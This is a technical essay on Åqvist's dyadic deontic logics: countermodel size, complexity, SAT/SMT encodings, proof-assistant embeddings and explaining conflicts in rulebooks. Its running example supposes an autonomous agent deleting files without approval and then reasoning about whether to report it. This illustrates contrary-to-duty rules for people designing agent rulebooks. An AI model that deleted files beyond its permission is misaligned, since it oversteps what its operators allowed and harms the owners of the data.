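For E, Rozplokhas meets these conditions with three groups of worlds:

- The *falsifying worlds* are one world where φ is false, one where C is false for each false □C, and one best A-world where B is false for each false O(B/A).
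- Each falsifying world has an *orbit* above it. For each trigger in φ that is true at some world better than the falsifying world in the old model, the orbit contains one such world.
- The *clouds* are three identical groups above the orbits. Each contains one world for every trigger in φ that is true anywhere in the old model.

Every world in cloud 1 is better than every world in the orbits, and the clouds form a loop like the three copies in the earlier circular model. So no world in an orbit or a cloud can be best for any trigger in φ, and none can make a true duty false.

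The ranking must not be transitive. Otherwise, we would lose the countermodel that supports the earlier claim that R1 does not entail O(¬u/t), where t means "it is Tuesday". In the old model, the falsifying world is a best Tuesday world where the agent deletes files without approval. Its orbit contains a better world, which is not a Tuesday. Each cloud contains a world for each trigger, including t, so each contains a Tuesday world. Transitivity would rank these Tuesday worlds above the falsifying world, which would then no longer be a best Tuesday world.

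The number of falsifying worlds is O(n), and each orbit or cloud has at most as many worlds as φ has triggers, so the model has O(n²) worlds. The model for a rulebook can be much smaller. Suppose the rulebook has 20 rules with different triggers, all of the form O(B/A), and we ask whether a further duty follows. If it does not, two falsifying worlds are enough. With 21 triggers, the model has at most 2 + 2 × 21 + 3 × 21 = 107 worlds. If the developer also records that each of the 20 triggers is possible, there are 22 falsifying worlds and the limit rises to 547. A permission also raises the limit, because it denies a duty and so needs its own falsifying world and orbit.

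### F, F+(CM) and G

The loop is allowed only in E, so the other systems need something else in its place.

In F, a single chain replaces the three clouds. Rozplokhas builds it by crossing off triggers from the top down, the same procedure used to show why F and G agree on rulebooks without permissions. The chain is above all the orbits but not directly above the falsifying worlds. The ranking has no cycles, but it is still not transitive.

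F+(CM) requires transitivity, so the chain above a falsifying world can contain only worlds that were better than it in the old model. Rozplokhas therefore gives each falsifying world its own chain of such worlds, which replaces its orbit and the common chain. Smoothness guarantees that there are enough best worlds among them. In G, all worlds must be comparable, so he groups equally good falsifying worlds together, places a chain above each group, and arranges the groups and chains in a single line. The number of worlds remains O(n²) in every case.

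The result for F was new. When a set of worlds has no best member, the usual reason is a cycle or an endless series of improvements. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and colleagues, in *Analytic proof theory for Åqvist’s system F*, illustrate the second with infinitely many people at risk of starvation. In one world the first person is saved, in the next the first two, and so on, so none of these worlds is the best. F forbids both situations, which is difficult to express as rules for building worlds one at a time.

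Two conflicting rules show the difficulty. Suppose that if the agent restores deleted files, it must notify their owner and must not wait for a reply. If it notifies the owner, it must restore the files and must wait. In F, these rules imply that the agent never restores files. Consider a best world among those where it restores files or notifies the owner. If it does either there, the corresponding rule makes it do the other too, so it would have to both wait and not wait. In E, the worlds where it restores files or notifies the owner can form a cycle in which each has a better one, so the conclusion does not follow.

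To derive conclusions of this kind without cut, Ciabattoni and colleagues needed a rule that lets a program assume Bet A while it tries to prove A. They compare it to a rule in the logic of mathematical provability. Their calculus decides F, but they could prove only a coNEXP bound, the class where a "no" answer may need a certificate of exponential length. The calculus also gave no way to construct countermodels. *Sequents vs Hypersequents for Aqvist Systems* (Ciabattoni and Tesi, 2024) defines a sequent calculus for F+(CM) that keeps a restricted form of cut.

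### Why the problem is coNP-complete

Validity is in coNP because every formula that is not a theorem has a countermodel with O(n²) worlds, which a program can check in polynomial time. The program works through the subformulas from shortest to longest and records the worlds where each is true. For O(B/A), it takes each A-world where B is false and looks for a better A-world. It also checks that the ranking has no cycles, is transitive, or is total, as the system requires. With 107 worlds and 21 duties, evaluating the duties takes at most about 240,000 comparisons between worlds.

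To show that the problem is coNP-complete, we also have to prove that it is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. The truth of a formula without O or □ at a world depends only on which letters are true there, so the formula is a theorem of E exactly when it is a tautology. Any program that decides E can therefore also decide whether a propositional formula is a tautology, which is a coNP-complete problem. The same argument applies to F, F+(CM) and G.

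Ciabattoni and colleagues had already shown that E is in coNP, with a saturated hypersequent as the certificate. They found this notable because their calculus in some sense translates E into S5+K, a logic that combines the operator □ from the modal logic S5 with the operator Bet from the modal logic K. The translation turns O(B/A) into □((A ∧ Bet ¬A) → B). S5+K has PSPACE complexity, so one might have expected the same for E.

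E is easier because it uses only a small part of the combined logic. In K, operators can be nested, and a formula with n layers can force a model to branch n times, which gives about 2ⁿ worlds. In HE+, Bet is never nested inside another Bet. When the program creates a better world, it removes the one Bet it started with, leaving a formula of E. A trigger may contain a duty, but this adds no further layer because duties are the same at all worlds.

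So the preference ranking makes the problem little harder in principle. Deciding whether a duty follows from a rulebook is about as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is a tautology, apart from a polynomial increase in size. But finding a countermodel can be much harder than checking one. With 107 worlds and 40 letters, there are 2⁴²⁸⁰ ways to assign truth values, before counting the possible rankings. No program could try them all, although Rozplokhas shows how to express the search as a propositional formula and give it to a SAT solver.

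All these results depend on a finite list of premises in a language without "every" and "some". Rozplokhas shows with an example that small models do not help with infinite lists. Adapted to the agent, the list contains, for each number n, the premise that the agent may delete exactly n files. Any finite part of this list has a finite model, but the whole list needs infinitely many worlds. A developer has to replace a rule about every file with one rule for each of a fixed number of files, or with a single letter that covers them all. In full first-order logic, which has "every" and "some", no program can decide validity.

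### Which answers come with short certificates

Every consistent set of rules has a small model, which is a short certificate of consistency. Satisfiability in E is therefore NP-complete. A developer who claims a rulebook is consistent can publish the model, and anyone can check it with a simple program without trusting the software that found it.

Inconsistent sets of rules probably don't all have short certificates. If they did, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists do not believe. A proof in HE+ is a certificate of inconsistency, and each of its branches is short. But the duties on the left split the search into up to three branches at a time, so the number of branches can grow exponentially.

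Even simple rules can cause this. Suppose a rulebook requires each of 31 jobs to run on one of 30 servers and forbids any two jobs from sharing a server. Counting the jobs and servers is enough to show that nobody can comply with both rules. But a proof without cut can't use counting as a lemma. It has to go through cases, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of servers.

Most conflicts in a rulebook are probably easier to prove than this. Deriving the explosion from O(r/u) and O(¬r/u) took five lines, and would still take five in a rulebook with a thousand other rules. The length of the proof depends on the rules that produce the conflict, so a program that isolates those rules can often give a short proof.

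The asymmetry affects the tests for conflicts in opposite ways. If the test for possible triggers in F finds no fault, the program can supply a model as evidence, but if it finds one, the evidence is a proof, which may be long. For the pair queries, two small countermodels, one for each duty, are enough to prove that a conflict is open. The earlier model with four worlds refutes both R2 and R5 at once. If the rulebook does settle the case, the program has to prove that one of the duties follows, and that answer may have no short certificate.

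## How do existing programs carry out the check?

Rozplokhas turns the question "Does φ have a countermodel with N worlds?" into a propositional formula that a SAT solver can check. If the solver finds an assignment that makes this formula true, the assignment describes the countermodel. If no such assignment exists and N is the most worlds a countermodel could need, φ is a theorem.

### The encoding

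The formula uses two kinds of variables. For each pair of worlds, p(i, j) means that world i is at least as good as world j. For each world and each subformula ψ of φ, v(i, ψ) means that ψ is true at world i. Clauses then force the variables to behave like a model:

| What the clauses express | Condition |
|---|---|
| φ has a countermodel | v(1, φ) is false |
| Truth of ¬B | v(i, ¬B) if and only if not v(i, B) |
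| Truth of □B | v(i, □B) if and only if v(j, B) for every world j |
| Truth of O(B/A) | v(i, O(B/A)) if and only if, for every world j: v(j, B), or not v(j, A), or some world t has p(t, j), not p(j, t), and v(t, A) |
| Transitivity, for F+(CM) and G | if p(i, j) and p(j, k), then p(i, k) |
| Totality, for G | p(i, j) or p(j, i) |

The clause for O(B/A) has the same three options at each world as the calculus HE+. For R2 in a two-world model, this means that in each world the agent reports, or it has made no unapproved deletion, or the other world is better and contains an unapproved deletion.

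System F requires a ranking without cycles. No short clause can express this directly, because a cycle may pass through any number of worlds. Rozplokhas therefore adds a second relation, with variables t(i, j), that must contain the ranking, be transitive, and never relate a world to itself. Any cycle in the ranking would make the second relation relate some world to itself, so the clauses exclude all cycles.

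The encoding in the appendix of Rozplokhas's paper describes a countermodel to φ, so φ is valid when the encoding is *unsatisfiable*. The appendix mistakenly gives the condition as φ being valid exactly when the encoding is valid, and a program that follows it literally would inherit the mistake.

### What fifty rules cost

The encoding has polynomial size but can still be large. Suppose a rulebook has 50 rules with 50 different triggers, and the developer runs the test in F for possible triggers by adding ◇A for each trigger A. Rozplokhas's construction then needs 51 falsifying worlds: one for the whole formula and one for each ◇A, because ◇A means that ¬A is not settled. Each of these worlds can have an orbit of 50 worlds, and the common chain can have 50 more, so the bound is 51 + 51 × 50 + 50 = 2,651 worlds.

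Transitivity needs a clause for every triple of worlds. For the second relation in F, that makes 2,651³, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁰, clauses. Each clause has three variables, so at four bytes per variable the clauses would fill more than 200 gigabytes.

*SMT-Based Automated Reasoning for Åqvist’s Deontic Logics* (Köll, 2025) presents a program that uses this encoding and Microsoft's SMT solver, Z3. Its size bound is coarser than the one above because the program does not work out which duties must be true and which must be false. It reserves a falsifying world for every □ and every O in the formula, including those in the 50 rules, which are premises and don't need one. This raises the number of falsifying worlds from 51 to 101.

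| System | Worlds, counting only what must be false | Worlds in Köll's bound | Transitivity clauses with Köll's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2,751 | 5,301 | none |
| F | 2,651 | 5,201 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| F+(CM) | 2,601 | 5,151 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| G | 2,601 | 101 | 1.0 × 10⁶ |

G is the exception because Köll uses a simpler construction for G, from Friedman and Halpern. This construction picks one world from the old model for each □ and each O and keeps the old ranking. E needs no transitivity clauses, but its clauses for duties still compare every pair of worlds for every rule, which means about 378 million comparisons for 2,751 worlds and 50 rules.

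Köll's program also searches in an inefficient order. It first looks for a countermodel at the full bound. If there is none, it reports that the formula is valid. If there is one, it starts again with one world, then two, and so on, until it finds the smallest. So even when a rulebook holds in a model with two worlds, the program must first solve the encoding with 5,201. Starting from one world and counting up would find that model almost at once, and only inconsistent rulebooks would reach the full bound.

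A program could also avoid the acyclicity clauses by using Z3's arithmetic. It would give each world a whole number and require that a better world always have a higher one. This takes one constraint per pair of worlds instead of one per triple, or about 7 million for 2,651 worlds. The check is simpler still for a rulebook without permissions or denied duties, which is consistent in F exactly when it is consistent in G. The developer can then run the test in G, where 101 worlds and about a million transitivity clauses are enough. SAT solvers routinely handle formulas of that size.

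### Köll's program and its test formulas

The program runs as a web application. A user types a formula, and the program parses it, reports any input errors, simplifies the formula, encodes it for the chosen system and passes it to Z3. It then reports that the formula is valid or displays a countermodel. Köll, Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas presented the approach in *SMT-Based Deontic Reasoning for Åqvist Logics* at IJCAR, a conference on automated reasoning, in July 2026.

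The thesis version tests only validity, so to check whether rules are consistent, a developer must enter the negation of their conjunction. For R1 to R3 this is `~(O(~u|true) & O(r|u) & O(~r|~u))`. A countermodel to this formula is a model of the rules, and the answer "valid" means the rules are inconsistent. The input language has no symbols for permission or possibility, so the developer has to write ◇u, for example, as `~[]~u`.

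Before encoding a formula, the program removes redundant parts, such as a ⊤ in a conjunction, a repeated disjunct or a double negation. To measure the benefit, Köll generated every formula up to depth two from ⊤, ⊥ and a few letters, leaving out implications and variants that differ only in the names of letters or the order of their parts. On the resulting 10,460 formulas, simplification cut formula size by 77%, encoding size by 55% and the average time per formula from 48 to 28 milliseconds.

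These results are weak evidence about rulebooks. A formula of depth two contains at most four different letters and at most three duties. The average bound on the number of worlds was 8.35 before simplification, so the solver never had to handle anything like the 5,201 worlds above. The formulas are also unusually easy to simplify. Of the 47 formulas of depth one or less, 34 contain ⊤ or ⊥, but nobody writes a rule such as "the agent must report and ⊤". R1 to R3 contain nothing to remove except in the notation for a duty without a trigger.

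Köll gives an average formula size of 98 symbols before simplification, but a formula of depth two has at most seven symbols, counting letters, constants and operators. Köll probably counted the symbols in some expanded form of the formulas. A more useful benchmark would measure how the running time grows across lists of 10, 20 and 50 rules, some with deliberate conflicts.

### Verdicts on the paradoxes

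Köll also tried the program on three well-known puzzles. For one of them, the gentle murder, it returns the two-world countermodel that Ciabattoni and colleagues had found using hypersequents.

The verdict on Chisholm's set is less certain. Köll records Jones's failure to help as settled, □¬h, where h stands for "Jones helps". The thesis gives a two-world model for system E, but Jones helps in the better world, so □¬h is false in the model. The model satisfies the weaker premise ¬h instead. With □¬h, the set behaves like the data-protection rules, and any model of it in E needs at least three worlds. A short, separate program that evaluates each premise in the finished model would have caught the mistake.

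The third puzzle comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit and concerns populations. Population A consists of people with excellent lives. A+ contains the same people and others whose lives are less good but still worth living. B has as many people as A+, all with lives slightly better than the average in A+ but worse than those in A. Many people find three judgments plausible:

- A is better than B.
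- A+ is at least as good as A.
- B is better than A+.

Köll expresses the judgments in Åqvist's language by following Parent and Benzmüller and reading "X is at least as good as Y" as P(X/X ∨ Y), which means that X is permitted given X or Y. "X is better than Y" also means that Y is forbidden under the same condition. The program finds the judgments consistent in E and inconsistent in F+(CM) and G. Köll also counts F among the systems that allow them.

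F allows them because the second judgment is weaker than the other two. A can be better than B and B better than A+, while A and A+ remain incomparable. This ranking has no cycle, because without transitivity A need not be better than A+. The three rules about deleting, quarantining and encrypting a file, however, were inconsistent in F because each required one option to be strictly better than another. A developer who checks a rulebook in only one system would miss such differences, so it is an advantage that Köll's program supports all four.

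### The logic inside a proof assistant

Work with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL started earlier. *Åqvist's Dyadic Deontic Logic E in HOL* (2018) describes how to turn it into a proof assistant for system E, and Parent and Benzmüller extended the work to stronger systems. HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which "every" and "some" can apply to properties and functions as well as to things. This makes it expressive enough to define the truth conditions of other logics.

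The method treats a formula as a function that assigns a truth value to each world. The expression λw. … stands for the function that gives, for each world w, the truth value of whatever follows the dot. The two special operators of E then need one line each:

- □A is λw. for every v, A(v).
- O(B/A) is λw. for every v, if A(v) and there is no x with A(x) and x ≻ v, then B(v).

The second line is the truth condition for best A-worlds. The user doesn't have to add Id, Sh and the others as axioms, because they follow from the definitions as theorems of HOL. To move to a stronger system, the user adds an assumption about the ranking, for example that it is transitive. Logicians call this method a shallow semantical embedding. "Shallow" means that formulas are written as HOL terms, not as separate data with their own grammar, so HOL's existing provers can work on them directly.

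Two tools do most of the searching. Sledgehammer calls external theorem provers to find a proof, and Nitpick looks for a countermodel. A user can state R1 and R3 as assumptions and use Sledgehammer to try to derive O(¬r). The user can then add R2 and the fact u, and use Nitpick to try to refute O(r). Isabelle checks every step of a proof itself, so the user does not have to trust the provers that found it.

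Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, made this method the basis of LogiKEy, a workbench for designing and testing systems of norms. They wanted it to help people control and govern autonomous systems. Benzmüller and colleagues describe four layers, which would look like this for the file-deleting agent:

| Layer | Contents in general | For the agent |
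|---|---|---|
| L0 | higher-order logic | the same |
| L1 | a logic defined in it | system E, or a rival logic |
| L2 | a theory of some domain | what counts as a deletion, a report or an approval |
| L3 | a concrete application | the rules R1 to R5 and a particular incident |

The developer can replace the logic in L1 and keep most of the other layers, which is useful when it is still unclear which logic suits the rules. The user can also investigate the logic itself. For example, Parent and Benzmüller used the embedding to verify which properties of the ranking correspond to which axioms. HOL also has quantifiers, so a single rule can cover every file.

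However, a search may end without an answer, because no procedure decides all of HOL. If Sledgehammer finds no proof and Nitpick finds no countermodel within its limits, the user has learned nothing about whether the duty follows. System E is decidable, and any formula that has a countermodel has one within a certain size. A general-purpose prover does not have this bound built in, but a user can supply it by hand, as Köll did when he compared the two approaches.

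His comparison covers three formulas:

| Formula | Isabelle/HOL | Köll's program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ∨ b ∨ O(a/b) ∨ □¬a ∨ □¬c ∨ □¬b | 8,559 ms | 338 ms | 25.3 |
| (O(b/a) ∧ O(c/a)) → O(d/a) | 2,783 ms | 1,057 ms | 2.6 |
| O(b/a) ∧ O(c/a) ∧ O(d/a) | 1,986 ms | 668 ms | 3.0 |

The thesis claims a speedup of up to 25 times on invalid formulas, but that figure comes from the first formula alone. Köll presents the second formula as valid, yet a single world where a, b and c are true and d is false refutes it. None of the three formulas is valid, so the comparison does not show which program is faster at proving that a duty follows. Köll also lists Isabelle/HOL as covering only E, which understates Parent and Benzmüller's work.

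For a propositional rulebook, Köll's program is still more convenient than Isabelle, since its users need to learn only a few symbols and it reliably reaches a verdict. Isabelle suits people who want to quantify over files or compare logics. Similar programs exist for other logics of norms. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) describes one for input/output logic, called rio.

### A test that looks at one world at a time

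Many rulebooks can be checked without a large encoding or a proof assistant. In 1991 Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl published a consistency test for lists of default rules such as "birds normally fly". Rozplokhas notes that for plain conditionals, F+(CM) and G both coincide with a well-known logic for such defaults, the system P of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor. The test therefore also works for duties.

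It depends on the notion of tolerance. A world violates O(B/A) if A is true there and B is false. A set of rules *tolerates* O(B/A) if there is a possible world where A and B are both true and no rule in the set is violated. Finding such a world is an ordinary satisfiability problem about a single world, with no ranking to search for. Anything the developer has recorded with □ goes in as an extra premise. The test runs as follows:

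1. Find every rule that the whole set tolerates. These rules form the first layer.
2. Remove them, and find every rule that the remaining set tolerates. These form the next layer.
3. Continue until no rules are left, in which case the rulebook is consistent, or until the remaining set tolerates none of its own rules, in which case it is inconsistent.

"Consistent" here means consistent with the assumption that every trigger is possible. For 50 rules, the test takes at most 1,275 calls to a SAT solver (50 + 49 + … + 1), each on a formula not much longer than the rulebook.

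Checking R1 to R3 takes four calls. In a world with no unapproved deletion and no report, the agent complies with R1 and R3 and does not trigger R2, so the whole set tolerates R1 and R3. It does not tolerate R2, because the agent can comply with R2 only after an unapproved deletion, which violates R1. R1 and R3 therefore form the first layer. Only R2 remains, and a world with a reported deletion satisfies it, so R2 forms the second layer.

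The layers also give a ranking. A world is worse the later the layer of the last rule it violates:

| World | Rules violated | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| no deletion, no report | none | best |
| deletion, report | R1 | middle |
| no deletion, report | R3 | middle |
| deletion, no report | R1 and R2 | worst |

This is the four-world ranking from Parent's treatment of Chisholm's sentences, with the two middle worlds tied. It meets the conditions of G and makes all three rules true.

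The same works for any rulebook that passes. Take a rule O(B/A) in some layer. When the test put the rule there, it found an A-world where B is true and which violates no rule in that layer or a later one. Every A-world where B is false violates O(B/A), so it ranks lower. B is therefore true in all the best A-worlds. Conversely, suppose the rules are consistent in F and every trigger is possible. As in the argument that F and G agree on such rulebooks, take a best world among those where at least one remaining trigger is true. It violates none of the remaining rules and complies with at least one, so the test can always place another rule, and the rulebook passes.

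For rulebooks without permissions, the test correctly determines whether the rules are consistent in F, F+(CM) and G. It detects opposite duties under one trigger in the first round, since complying with one violates the other. It also detects the three rules in a circle, because every way of complying with one of them violates another. The test does not work for E, where both of these sets of rules are consistent.

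In F+(CM) and G, the test can also show whether a consistent rulebook entails a duty O(D/C). One adds the opposite duty, O(¬D/C), and runs the test again. If the enlarged set fails, O(D/C) follows. For example, R1 to R3 together with O(r) fail in the first round, because an unapproved deletion violates R1, a report without such a deletion violates R3, and the absence of a report violates O(r). So O(¬r) follows, as deontic detachment requires. The pair queries therefore need at most two runs of the test for each pair of rules. This method does not work in F, because F lacks axiom CM and some duties that follow in F+(CM) do not follow in F.

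A rule can be in a later layer without being a contrary-to-duty rule. R4, which requires deletion when malware is spreading, is also in the second layer because the agent cannot follow it without violating R1. The resulting ranking places every situation with an outbreak below the best situation without one, so the exception is again treated as prohibited. The test is a faster way to compute what the logic entails, so it has the same faults as the logic.

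Permissions need more work. In F+(CM), a program can check them one at a time by adding each permission P(B/A) to the duties as if it were the duty O(B/A) and running the test. If every run succeeds, the permissions are also consistent together, because the resulting models can be combined with worlds from different models left incomparable. G does not allow incomparable worlds, so permissions that are each consistent with the duties may be inconsistent together, as P(p/u) and P(u/p) are when added to R2 and R5. A developer working in G then has to use the full encoding, but the linear bound on the number of worlds keeps it manageable. For example, 50 rules with possible triggers and ten permissions need at most 111 worlds.

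## What do countermodels and proofs tell the author of the rules?

Rules are inconsistent exactly when no model makes them all true, so when a rulebook fails a consistency check, the program has no model of the clash to display. The author needs a proof of the contradiction, or at least a short list of the rules that produce it. Countermodels explain why a duty that the author wanted does not follow from the rules.

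| Question | Evidence for "yes" | Evidence for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Are the rules consistent? | a model of the rules | a smallest conflicting set of rules, with a proof |
| Does this duty follow? | the rules it follows from, with a proof | a countermodel |

The author should ask about consistency first, since an inconsistent rulebook entails every duty and any explanation of a duty would then be worthless.

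In *Deontic Explanations*, Ciabattoni and colleagues call countermodels "often the most effective (if not the only) way" to show that an obligation does not hold. *Dyadic Obligations*, also by Ciabattoni and colleagues, says that countermodels explain why "something should not be done", which is too strong, because the absence of a duty is not a prohibition. A countermodel to O(r/u) shows only that the agent need not report. To show that the agent must not report, the author of the rules has to prove O(¬r/u).

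### Two countermodels for one gap

R2 requires a report after an unapproved deletion, and R5 forbids any report that would expose personal data. When both triggers are true, neither O(r/u ∧ p) nor O(¬r/u ∧ p) follows, as two small models show.

| Model | Better world | Worse world | Duty it refutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy first | The agent deletes files without approval. A report would expose nothing, and the agent files one. | The agent deletes files without approval. A report would expose personal data, and the agent files none. | O(r/u ∧ p) |
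| Reporting first | There is no unapproved deletion. A report would expose personal data, and the agent files none. | The agent deletes files without approval. A report would expose personal data, and the agent files one. | O(¬r/u ∧ p) |

R2 and R5 are true in both models. In the privacy-first model, for example, the best world with a deletion contains a report, and the only world where a report would expose personal data contains no report.

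The author can read each model as a policy. Under the first, an agent that deletes temporary files reports the deletion, but an agent that deletes customer records doesn't report it, to protect the customers. Under the second, an agent that has deleted nothing keeps personal data out of the log, but an agent that has deleted customer records reports the deletion even if the report exposes personal data. The rules allow both policies, and the author probably wants only one.

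The agent deletes files in both worlds of the privacy-first model, so R1 is false there. This happens because the query included only R2 and R5. If we add a world with no deletion, no exposure and no report, and rank it above the other two, R1 and R3 hold as well, and O(r/u ∧ p) still fails. A program should therefore include the whole rulebook in every query. Otherwise its countermodels may break rules that the author takes for granted.

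Suppose the author decides that privacy comes first and adds:

- **R6.** If the agent deletes files without approval and a report would expose personal data, it must not file one: O(¬r/u ∧ p).

R6 is false in the reporting-first model, so that model no longer satisfies all the rules. R6 is true in the privacy-first model, so this former countermodel now proves that R6 is consistent with the other rules. In the query for R2 and R5, exactly one of the two duties now follows, which closes the gap.

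As a side effect of the repair, Sh turns R6 into O(p → ¬r/u), which together with R2 yields O(¬p/u). This means that, given an unapproved deletion, a report ought not to be one that would expose personal data. It is the prohibited exception again, now under the trigger u. The author can accept it if deleting customer records is worse than deleting other files. The opposite choice, O(r/u ∧ p), combines with R5 to give O(¬u/p), which only repeats R1 for a special case.

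Narrowing R2 to O(r/u ∧ ¬p), so that R2 and R5 never apply together, removes the conflict in E, but the author still needs R6. R5 still does not carry over to the narrower case, and the reporting-first model still satisfies all the rules while the agent files the report. Narrowing R2 is a natural repair in answer set programming, where *Sorting Strategies for Interactive Conflict Resolution in ASP* (2023) defines a conflict as two rules whose conditions can hold together and whose conclusions contradict each other.

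Often the sensible answer is a third action, such as sending the security team a summary without personal data. If s stands for sending this summary, the rule should be O(s ∧ ¬r/u ∧ p), because O(s/u ∧ p) would not forbid filing the full report too.

### Why a duty holds

Suppose instead that a duty does follow and the author wants to know why. In *Deontic Explanations*, Ciabattoni and colleagues define a *minimal explanation* of a statement A as a part Γ of the rulebook that meets two conditions:

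1. Γ entails A.
2. No other part of the rulebook both follows from Γ and entails A.

(They call the statement the "explanans" and the reasons the "explanandum", which reverses the usual terms.)

The second condition picks out the weakest sufficient reasons, which aren't always the fewest. Suppose the rulebook contains R2 and a rule that after an unapproved deletion the agent must both report and stop deleting. Either rule alone entails the duty to report, but R2 follows from the longer rule, so only R2 counts as a minimal explanation.

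Taken literally, the condition excludes too much. If a rulebook states a duty twice, in two equivalent formulas, each formula rules out the other as an explanation, so the duty has none. A program should reject Γ only if the competing part is strictly weaker than Γ or is a smaller part of Γ.

Ciabattoni and her colleagues illustrate the definition with Austrian traffic law. One rule requires drivers to use their lights in bad weather, another requires the same in darkness, and a third requires a toll on federal highways. The two rules about lights together explain the duty to use lights in bad weather or darkness, and the explanation leaves out the toll rule because it is irrelevant.

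When there are several minimal explanations, the *complete explanation* is their disjunction. In poor visibility, a driver may use low beams alone or low beams with fog lights. Each permission entails that the driver may use low beams, so the complete explanation of that conclusion is "the first permission or the second".

A *contrastive explanation* answers questions of the form "Why must I do A, when in other cases I may do B?" Fact C rather than fact D explains this if three conditions hold:

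1. A is now obligatory because of C, in the sense of the detached ought.
2. A and B cannot both be true.
3. B is permitted given D, and either the rules and known facts do not entail D, or C entails D.

The definition also works with "must" and "may" swapped. The example is a ban on driving vehicles longer than 12 metres, with an exception for those that exceed the limit by at most 500 millimetres because of aerodynamic devices. If we know only that a lorry is longer than 12 metres, its length explains why it must stay off the road, and a small excess due to such a device does not. Once we learn that it has the device and exceeds the limit only slightly, this more specific fact explains why it may drive. Its length alone no longer explains a ban, because the third condition fails.

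For R2 and R3, the definition gives the expected answer that the agent must report because it deleted files without approval, and that otherwise it could have stayed silent. (The permission to stay silent follows from R3 in F, but the author has to add it in E.) For R2 and R5 without R6, the definition gives no answer when both u and p are known, which is the right result for an open conflict. Neither fact entails the other, so neither "u rather than p" nor "p rather than u" qualifies.

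### Finding a smallest conflict

A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* is an inconsistent set of rules that becomes consistent if we remove any one of them. The rulebook may contain another conflict with fewer rules, because "minimal" means only that every rule in the subset is needed to make it inconsistent.

*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) uses a simple method called deletion filtering. The program removes one rule at a time and leaves it out if the remaining rules are still inconsistent. The background facts stay in place. For example, the program can start with R1 to R5 and the second team's rule that the agent must not report an unapproved deletion, O(¬r/u). One background fact is that every trigger is possible, and the program checks consistency in F.

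| Rule taken out | Are the remaining rules consistent? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | no | leaves it out |
| R2 | yes | puts it back |
| R3 | no | leaves it out |
| R4 | no | leaves it out |
| R5 | no | leaves it out |
| O(¬r/u) | yes | puts it back |

After six checks, R2 and the second team's rule remain.

Goldszmidt and Pearl's layered test can shorten the work, because when it fails, the rules it could not place are inconsistent on their own. Here it places R1, R3 and R5 in the first layer but cannot place R2, R4 or O(¬r/u). R4 is among these only because an agent that obeys it deletes files and then has to break one of the other two. Filtering these three rules removes R4.

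The same program can explain why a duty holds. Rules entail a statement exactly when they are inconsistent with its negation, so the program adds the negation to the background and filters the rules. If the author asks why the agent ought not to file a deletion report, the program returns R1 and R3. The author can probably see how two rules produce the duty, but for a longer list also needs the proof, which shows how the rules combine.

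A rulebook can contain many minimal conflicts, which is why *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) stresses the need to list more than one. Suppose 20 rules each require the agent to run a different job, but the server can run at most nine. Any ten of these rules form a minimal conflict, so the server's limit alone creates 184,756 of them.

*Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) describes a common way to list conflicts. The program picks a set of rules it has not yet explored. If the set is inconsistent, the program shrinks it to a minimal conflict. If the set is consistent, the program adds rules until no more can be added without a conflict. The rules left out in the second case form a *minimal correction set*, meaning that removing them all makes the rulebook consistent but removing only some of them does not.

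Correction sets are more useful for repair because each one contains at least one rule from every minimal conflict. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) traces this relation to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work. Suppose a rulebook contains both the conflict between R2 and the second team's rule and the circle of three rules about deleting, quarantining and encrypting a file. Its author can repair it by removing one rule from the pair and one from the circle, which gives six correction sets. The program cannot determine which of the six the author would prefer, and rewriting a rule is often better than removing it.

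Because the background is kept in place, the program lists only rules even when the mistake is in a □ sentence, such as a wrong limit on the number of jobs. Authors may not think to look beyond the rules. In the experiments in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), most participants explained a contradiction by changing or discarding a conditional rule, and fewer by rejecting a fact. It would be prudent to run the filter again with the □ sentences removable too.

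### Can the author read the answer?

Köll's program draws countermodels with at most three worlds as graphs, because the lines then never need to cross. For larger countermodels, it shows a matrix of which worlds are at least as good as which, and a text list.

Even for R2 and R5, a countermodel can exceed this limit. A model that refutes both O(r/u ∧ p) and O(¬r/u ∧ p) needs at least four worlds. Both rules apply in two of them, one with a report and one without. R2 then requires a better world with a deletion but no exposure, and R5 requires a better world with exposure but no deletion. Two pictures of two worlds each are easier to read than one picture of four, so a program should not combine queries just to save time.

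Countermodels in E can also contain circles of betterness that mean nothing to the author. For example, P(r/u) does not follow from R2 and ◇u, and every finite countermodel contains a circle of worlds with deletions, each better than the next. A model that Ciabattoni and colleagues read off a failed proof search may even contain a world that is better than itself. No one could adopt a policy that ranked worlds in these ways. A circle is informative only when the author's own judgments form one, as Parfit's judgments about populations do.

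It is better to search in G first, because a countermodel found there refutes the duty in all four systems and its worlds form a simple ranking from best to worst. If the program finds countermodels only in E, it can report, without showing a countermodel, that the conclusion follows if we assume there is a best world for every possible trigger.

Other countermodels look absurd because the author has left out a fact. Let d again stand for "the agent deletes files recoverably but without approval", and suppose the author asks whether R1 forbids d. If nobody has recorded □(d → u), the answer is no, and the countermodel is a single world where d is true and u is false, so the agent both deletes files without approval and does not. Once the author records the missing fact, O(¬d) follows. An absurd countermodel is useful if the author responds by looking for a missing fact instead of adding an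 unnecessary rule.

Köll describes the program as accessible to non-experts, but the evaluation measures running times, not whether anyone understands the output. There seems to be no user study of countermodels or conflict explanations for any of Åqvist's logics. The closest evidence is not encouraging, and it comes from Alloy, a tool software engineers use to search for models of a specification.

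Danas, Nelson and colleagues (2017), in *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, asked students to repair a scheme for freeing computer memory that failed when stored objects referred to each other in a cycle. Of 35 students who saw only minimal counterexamples, 28 gave up and went back to Alloy's ordinary output. Three of the other seven correctly ruled out all cycles, but another three ruled out only objects that refer to themselves, the simplest case and the one minimal counterexamples show. Counterexamples with as many facts as possible did no better, as only two of the 15 students who kept using them found the right repair. These groups are small, and "minimal" here means without superfluous facts, whereas Köll minimises the number of worlds. Still, an author who sees one tiny countermodel may likewise repair only the case it shows.

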